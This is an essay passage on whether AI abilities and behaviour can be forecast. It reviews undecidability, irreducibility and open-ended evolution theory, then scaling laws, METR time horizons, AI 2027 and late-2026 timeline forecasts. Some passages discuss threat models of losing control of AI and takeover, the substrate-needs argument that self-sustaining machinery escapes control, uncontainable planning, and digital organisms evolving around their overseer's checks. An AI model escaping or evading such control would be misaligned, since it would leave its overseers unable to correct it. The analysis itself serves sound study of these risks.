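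Yampolskiy quotes a stronger view from the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, that there are fundamental limits to verifying that code will always behave well "unless we execute the code". This is too pessimistic about proof, since programmers do prove such things about particular programs. Executing the code also shows less than this view implies, because a program that behaved well for a year may still behave badly later.

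Undecidability also doesn't rule out statistical forecasts. The theorems are about methods that must be right about every program, including programs contrived to defeat them. A forecaster who is right about 90% of the systems that companies actually build contradicts no theorem. Nobody has shown that the abilities of real AI systems are often hard to predict for the same reason as those of the contrived programs.

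### Computational irreducibility

Even when we could compute the answer to a question, the computation may take too long to be useful as a forecast. We can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million without a million additions, because the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives it at once. A process is *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that no method finds its outcome much faster than running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s and developed it in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

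One of Wolfram's examples is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change at the same time. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of these two statements is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1 in a row of zeros, the pattern grows to 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle digits start 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue without any obvious order. Nobody has found a way to get the millionth middle digit without most of the work of computing the rows before it, or proved that no such way exists.

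If a self-improving system were computationally irreducible, a complete forecast would take about as much computing as the system itself. The forecast would be ready in time only if the forecaster had a faster computer, which is unlikely when AI companies already run their systems on some of the largest computers. Detailed forecasts of how the system will behave and how fast it will improve would therefore be impractical.

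A process can be irreducible in its details and still follow simple rules overall. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied rows of cells like Wolfram's. They grouped the cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules for how the blocks changed, ignoring details within each block. They found some irreducible processes are predictable at this coarser level. Similarly, engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

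A measure of ability is coarse in the same way, because a benchmark combines the results of hundreds or thousands of separate tasks into one score. Scaling laws forecast a language model's average error from the size of its training run without predicting any single answer. We can't tell from irreducibility alone whether a coarse rule like this exists for a particular ability, or how long it will hold, so we have to find out by measurement.

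### Open-ended evolution and undecidability

A more ambitious theorem connects lasting growth with unpredictability. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, consider a system that starts in a known state and changes step by step under a fixed rule. They call the system adapted at a given time if a short program can compute its environment from its state. For example, an organism that has to find food on a grid is adapted if a fixed set of rules turns its genetic code into the food's coordinates.

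Kolmogorov complexity is a crude measure of growth, since even a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will produce strings of ever higher complexity. The theorem therefore uses three stricter measures, one of which is *sophistication*. To find it, we divide a nearly shortest description of a string into a program, which captures the structure, and data, which fills in the random details, and measure only the length of the program. A million coin tosses have almost no sophistication because nearly the whole description is data, and a million zeros have almost none because a tiny program can print them.

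Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use *strong open-ended evolution* to mean that complexity keeps rising without repeatedly falling back to low levels. They prove that if the complexity of a system's adapted states grows in this way, no program can list all the times when the system is adapted, and any program can find only a limited number of them.

To see why, suppose that a program could list these times. Combined with the system's rule, it could compute the *n*th adapted state from *n* alone. All the structure in that state would come from the program, whose length is fixed, while *n* would only be data. For infinitely many states, sophistication could then exceed a constant by at most a term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is about 5 for the billionth state. Complexity would therefore keep returning to a low level, which contradicts strong open-ended evolution.

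Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that a system must be unpredictable for its complexity to keep growing. But their theorem can also be read as a limit on growth. An isolated program computes the full list of its own states, so by the same reasoning this list can't have strong open-ended growth. Only some selection of the states could, and no program could make that selection. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) restates the result this way, as a proof that no decidable system with computable dynamics is open-ended in this sense.

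The theorem does not set a ceiling on ability. A chess program can get much stronger by searching more positions with the same code, without becoming structurally more complex. The theorem also assumes a deterministic system with infinitely many possible states, whereas real computers have limited memory and receive new information from outside. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for any adequate measure of complexity, but they have proved it for only three measures.

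Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, propose how living things might get past such limits. They conjecture that an organism that encodes patterns from its environment will eventually meet patterns its code can't express. Major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular life, would resolve this conflict by creating new ways to encode information. If they are right, the terms that describe the current stage couldn't describe the next one. But this is a hypothesis about biology, and it doesn't prove that the same holds for machines.

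### Chaitin's evolving software

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of strong open-ended evolution, based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin wanted to prove mathematically that Darwinian evolution works, so he designed a version simple enough to analyse. Each organism is a program that calculates a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is also a program, chosen at random, with shorter programs more likely. It takes the current organism as input and produces a new one, which replaces the current one if it is fitter.

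*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) explains that evolution in the model it describes never runs out of things to improve because fitness is measured in whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Progress also needs new ideas as well as longer programs. For example, two nines give 18 when added, 81 when multiplied, and more than 387 million when one is raised to the power of the other.

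But no program can compute this fitness in every case. A mutated organism may run for ever without producing a number, and the search would have to detect this to reject it. The *busy beaver function*, which gives the most steps a program of a given size can run before stopping, grows faster than any function a program can compute. For simple machines with one to five internal states, the longest runs last 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps, and the value for six states is unknown.

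In another version of the model, organisms try to approximate a number called Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The first *n* binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs of up to *n* digits halt. One could run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that finish until the total matched the known digits. Any program of up to *n* digits that was still running would never halt, because adding its probability would make the total exceed Ω.

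Evolution in this model finds the digits surprisingly quickly. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Chaitin showed that reaching *n* bits of complexity takes on the order of

*n*<sup>2</sup> (log *n*)<sup>2</sup> mutations.

For 100 bits, this is about 440,000, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant factor. If every digit string were equally likely at each mutation, the time would grow exponentially, to about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, for 100 bits. Abrahão later found the same rate for programs with limited running time.

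In Chaitin's model, we know that progress has no upper limit and how fast it is on average, although no program can work out in advance which organisms will appear. Some forecasts of progress are therefore possible even when behaviour is undecidable. However, the formula counts only mutations, not the work of testing them. In the original model no computer could do the tests, and in practice testing often takes most of the time, as it did for Thompson's circuit.

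Hernández-Orozco and colleagues admit that the example may look unnatural, but defend it by comparing a surviving species to a program that hasn't halted yet. We can tell when a species has died out, but we may never be able to know that it will keep adapting.

### Open-endedness for an observer

A definition that depends on uncomputable measures is hard to apply to a real system. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, instead define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended if its output meets two conditions:

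- It is *novel*: for every *t* and every later item *T*, there is a still later item *T*′ with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- It is *learnable*: if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*).

In other words, the series always goes on to produce items that are harder to predict, but seeing more of it makes any particular item easier to predict. A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the overall pattern of the noise has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

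Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as open-ended during its training. It kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and people could improve their results against it by studying those strategies. Another agent, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended for only about a month, after which its new abilities began to level off because the tasks weren't varied enough and its neural network was too small.

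Under this definition, "open-ended" partly means that distant items are hard to predict, so calling a system open-ended does not explain why it is unpredictable. We have to observe that it is unpredictable before we can call it open-ended, and no finite series of observations can show that novelty will continue for ever.

The answer also depends on the observer and on what counts as a prediction error. An aircraft design might be novel and learnable for an engineering student, meaningless to a mouse and obvious to a much more intelligent alien. Someone predicting AlphaGo's moves would have found it open-ended, but someone predicting only whether it would beat human players would have stopped being surprised once it always won.

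Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended to people, because it has to keep making discoveries that no person could match. If so, we could never predict its later discoveries as well as its earlier ones from the same starting point, but we could keep learning from it and revising our forecasts. The definition alone doesn't prove their position, since a chess program can be superhuman without ever changing.

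### The substrate-needs argument

*Substrate Needs Convergence* describes a theory from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained much of Landry's reasoning to AI researchers. They claim that, over the very long run, evolutionary pressure will gradually push artificial general intelligence towards expanding itself, until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. The theory applies to machinery that can maintain itself without people, including whatever mines, power stations and chip factories it needs.

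Such machinery would have to keep replacing worn-out parts and learning new code, so its parts and code would vary. Some variants would affect their surroundings in ways that helped them last or spread, and these would become more common whatever goals the designers had given the system. Hardware also needs different conditions than people do, such as the extreme heat used to make chips. Landry and Ellen conclude that selection would slowly change the environment to suit the machinery. They think no built-in control system could prevent this, because it could model only a small part of the effects it had to correct.

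In the discussion of Ellen's post *The Control Problem*, one critic accepted this danger as plausible but denied that it was logically inevitable. The critic argued that societies can resist a temptation for many generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows, and that a superhuman system might resist so reliably that no failure would be expected even over geological time. The critic added that machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that selection isn't a decision, so even if some machines left the Earth, others would stay. He also thought that examples from human society don't apply to self-sufficient machinery.

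The critic seems right that evolution is not inevitable. Evolution needs inherited variation, and computers can copy code far more reliably than cells copy DNA. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit. If a system keeps three independent copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong bit falls to about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further.

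Ellen's side has a better case about code that is supposed to change. Comparing copies can protect a fixed rule, but it can't show whether something newly learned is harmful. When Charles Ofria tried to stop the programs in his digital world from evolving to copy faster, they twice evolved ways around his checks. His third method worked, so the experiment shows that control can be difficult but doesn't support the claim that it must fail. A control system also doesn't need to predict the effects of every change if it can reject those whose effects it can't predict. It is still unclear how many changes a system could reject and still maintain itself in a changing world.

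*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the theory is true. Without an estimate of how strong the selection would be, we can't tell whether the predicted change would take decades or longer than the Sun will last. According to the theory, we can foresee the end but not the individual steps, as in the chess case. But thousands of finished chess games support such a forecast, whereas nobody has ever observed self-sustaining machinery.

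### Which forecasts the arguments affect

| Argument | Ceiling | Pace | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's proof and Vinge's principle | Not affected; both assume superior ability | Not affected | No unaided forecast of every decision |
| Undecidability | No method works for every program | No general limit on how long to wait | No method works for every program |
| Computational irreducibility | Not affected directly | A detailed forecast may come too late | A detailed forecast may come too late |
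| The theorem of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues | Limits some kinds of complexity, not ability | Adaptation times can't be listed | Later adaptations can't be listed |
| Chaitin's model | Known to be unlimited | Known on average | Not computable |
| The definition by Hughes and colleagues | Depends on what the observer measures | Depends on what the observer measures | Later output is harder to predict |
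| Substrate needs | Not addressed | No rate given | Claims to predict the long-run result |

Unpredictable behaviour can still make the limit of a system's abilities hard to estimate when the system finds an option that nobody knew existed. Yampolskiy describes MIRI's idea of *strong cognitive uncontainability*, in which an agent uses facts we don't know to form plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as likely to work. Layzell's evolved radio did something similar on a tiny scale. People in the tenth century could hardly have estimated what a twentieth-century army could do, because they didn't know enough physics to imagine its weapons.

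The limits of a system's abilities are easier to predict in subjects we understand well. We know enough chemistry to be confident that no machine, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Michael Nielsen similarly argued that the laws of physics let us rule out some futures even after machines become dominant. We understand human psychology much less well, so an estimate of how persuasive a machine could become is more likely to miss the method that turns out to matter.

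## How well have forecasts of AI capability done?

Researchers can predict a language model's average error quite accurately before they train it. Forecasters have done much worse at predicting when models will acquire particular abilities, sometimes expecting them too early and sometimes too late. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. Since about 2021, most panels of forecasters have underestimated progress, at least on tests that a computer can score.

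### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is a measure of average error, which is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that

loss is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

where *C* is the computation that training uses. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the computation. Later versions of the formula add a constant, because some text would surprise even a perfect model. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

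Scaling laws don't predict which skills a model will have. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model learns arithmetic, so its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1. Its average loss falls by about 0.0003, out of a total of perhaps 2, and nobody looking at the average would notice. The laws also assume that developers keep the same training recipe, but many recent gains came from reinforcement learning after the main training.

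### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example was a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations scored close to zero, and above that level scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way too, developers would get no warning from smaller models.

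Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and it earns a point only if all ten are right. Its average score is then *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The score appears to jump even though the model improves steadily at digits. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became smooth. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

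Later work supported parts of both papers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on several tests, models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth curves that could be fitted using only the weaker models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would begin to succeed at it without that training. In their best case, the prediction worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That gives only about a year's warning, since training computation has grown three- to fourfold a year, according to an estimate in *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post.

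"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) is right that many apparent jumps in ability come from how performance was scored, but this doesn't solve the forecasting problem. A ten-digit answer with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so for the accountant the ability really does arrive suddenly. It is also much easier to find a smooth curve after seeing the results than to choose the right one beforehand.

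### METR's time horizon

Since 2025, many forecasts have relied on a measure from METR that avoids benchmark scores. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve like this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, stresses that the horizon measures hours of human work, not the machine's running time. An agent with a four-hour horizon may always succeed at some four-hour tasks and always fail at others, so it doesn't necessarily have an even chance at each one.

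When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 25 minutes at a success rate of 80% (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures make *k* about 0.8, so GPT-5 should have succeeded at about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks and put the same model's horizon at about 3 hours 34 minutes, which suggests that the absolute numbers are less reliable than the trend.

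METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold per year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the January revision put the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for those released in 2025 alone. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, horizons grow more than tenfold per year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning. Commenters pointed out that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the earlier trend while its 50% horizon rose well above it, and some suspected measurement noise.

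METR can locate the 50% point only if it has tasks that a model often fails, and by spring 2026 it had almost none. In May it could report only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considered any measurement above that unreliable with its existing tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues published an updated version in November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If those figures are right, the slowdown has not yet begun.

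The models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that extends the horizon trend therefore applies to work that someone can check, and it could be right even if AI remained poor at choosing research questions.

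### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. On a test of general knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. However, image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading images improved less than they expected.

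The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute's 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

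People who follow AI much more closely have also underestimated its progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that several models in a row, up to early 2026, beat its author's expectations for programming. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was well above that. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, says his most obvious mistake has been expecting slower progress, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

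Most of these misses concern tests, which developers can train their models to pass, so the misses are weaker evidence about when AI will do whole jobs. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, counts the prediction as clearly wrong.

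Some forecasts are too vague to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with naming a date for "powerful AI", but its author had to work out a precise meaning for the phrase before explaining why he thought the forecast would fail.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes events almost month by month. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. But Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, that the others' medians were later still, and that readers could take the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. FutureSearch (2025), which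 worked on the timeline with the *AI 2027* team, had predicted that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the others thought.

At first, progress fell behind the scenario. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's page noted that the best score on SWE-bench was about 75%, while the scenario had 85% by the end of that month. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, graded its own predictions and found overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted amount, but the speed-up AI gave programmers was only 17% of the predicted one. The project later explained that its estimate of this speed-up had been too high from the start, because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

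The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. About three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That update estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland's own median was January 2030, and he gave an 80% chance that the milestone would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

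METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. The most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. Within about a year and a half, the group had therefore overestimated and then underestimated how fast AI would speed up research.

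They explain their reasoning much better than most forecasters do, in enough detail for others to find the mistakes. But in the August update they were somewhat encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, programming speed-ups and revenue, gave similar dates. That agreement evidently did not make the forecast stable.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The August update was mainly about an *automated coder*, a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The November update is about a *superhuman AI researcher*, which roughly means that the company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All its authors expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before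 2028. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) puts their individual dates for AI that beats top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. He expects AI research to accelerate much as mathematics has. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI-driven advances in mathematics during October surpassed those of the previous decade. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. He also puts the risk of losing control of AI within the year at more like 10% than 1%, a forecast that concerns behaviour as well as ability. Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of three lectures, says that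 no quantitative model or comparable past event can supply a probability of a takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion.

Mowshowitz thinks people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50% and worries that others are overreacting to a single report. METR's *Notes* summarise a simpler model that Thomas Kwa published in February, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

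The most distant dates come mostly from people who use more demanding definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asks when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree this has happened before 2100. The researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about a decade away, mainly because companies still had to make their agents work reliably.

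| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a 1/3 chance within a year |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
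| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, June 2026 | Better than top professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

### How much one assumption moves the date

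The August update contains a model with only three inputs. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, then *u* − 1 is the gain from using it. The model assumes that this gain doubles every *D* months until the speed-up reaches a target *U*, so

months to wait = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings or 21 months, and so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

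| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Target | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | February 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because two researchers he respects thought progress felt slower. Using 5 months instead of 3.5 makes the date six months later, and using 7 would make it 15 months later. The target matters less than the doubling time, since raising it by more than half adds only four months.

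The last row uses a value from a METR study that probably underestimated today's speed-up, and Kokotajlo regards that value as something like a lower bound. Almost nine doublings would then remain, so every extra month of doubling time would delay the automated coder by almost nine months. Forecasters who disagree about today's speed-up can therefore make predictions that are years apart, even if they agree about the trend.

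### Why the dates differ

Forecast dates for AGI vary partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus's two questions have similar numbers of forecasters, but their dates are four years apart because the second has stricter criteria. Ballerano reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra could count as AGI, while also describing the idea as blurred and even "spiritual". OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI more precisely, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anyone comparing forecasts has to check that they are about the same thing, because two people who give different dates may still expect the same events in 2028.

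Forecasters also rely on different data. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are too tidy, because a computer has to be able to mark them. He prefers new figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. METR similarly found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

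This evidence is good reason to doubt that a one-week horizon means AI can do a week of an ordinary employee's work. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because Naam's comparison covers only a few months. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, while the November forecasts rely heavily on METR's findings at Anthropic. Naam and the forecasts could therefore both be right about the companies their data come from.

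The remaining disagreement is about feedback. In the three-input model, the doubling time never changes. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, because better AI speeds up the research, the automated coder arrives in February 2028 rather than May. If each takes 10% longer, it arrives in September. The difference is much greater over ten doublings, which take 50 months at a constant five months each, 33 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 80 months if each is 10% longer. People who disagree strongly about feedback can therefore give similar dates for the next milestone, but not for superintelligence.

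### When AI does the research

Nearly all the trends in these forecasts come from a period when people did most of the research. Companies hired more researchers and bought more computers each year, and growth was fairly steady. Extending these trends assumes that the inputs will keep growing in the same way. That assumption may fail if AI supplies much of the research. The trend could then bend upwards or flatten, depending on the returns to research, *r*, and on the compute bottleneck. Past forecasts did not test the effect of either factor when AI leads the research.

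Lifland and colleagues tried to allow for this by keeping their old model and discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, and a later date when they also required a lower speed-up in May 2026. But the present situation was very unlikely under the model, and they could not establish why the model was wrong. If its structure is at fault, the few simulations that matched may be no more reliable than the rest. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations use figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent of one another.

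A good record of forecasting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast a system that improves itself. Nobody has a record of forecasting such systems yet. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is specific enough to check soon after that year ends, but it will not have had a fair test if companies or governments slow development.
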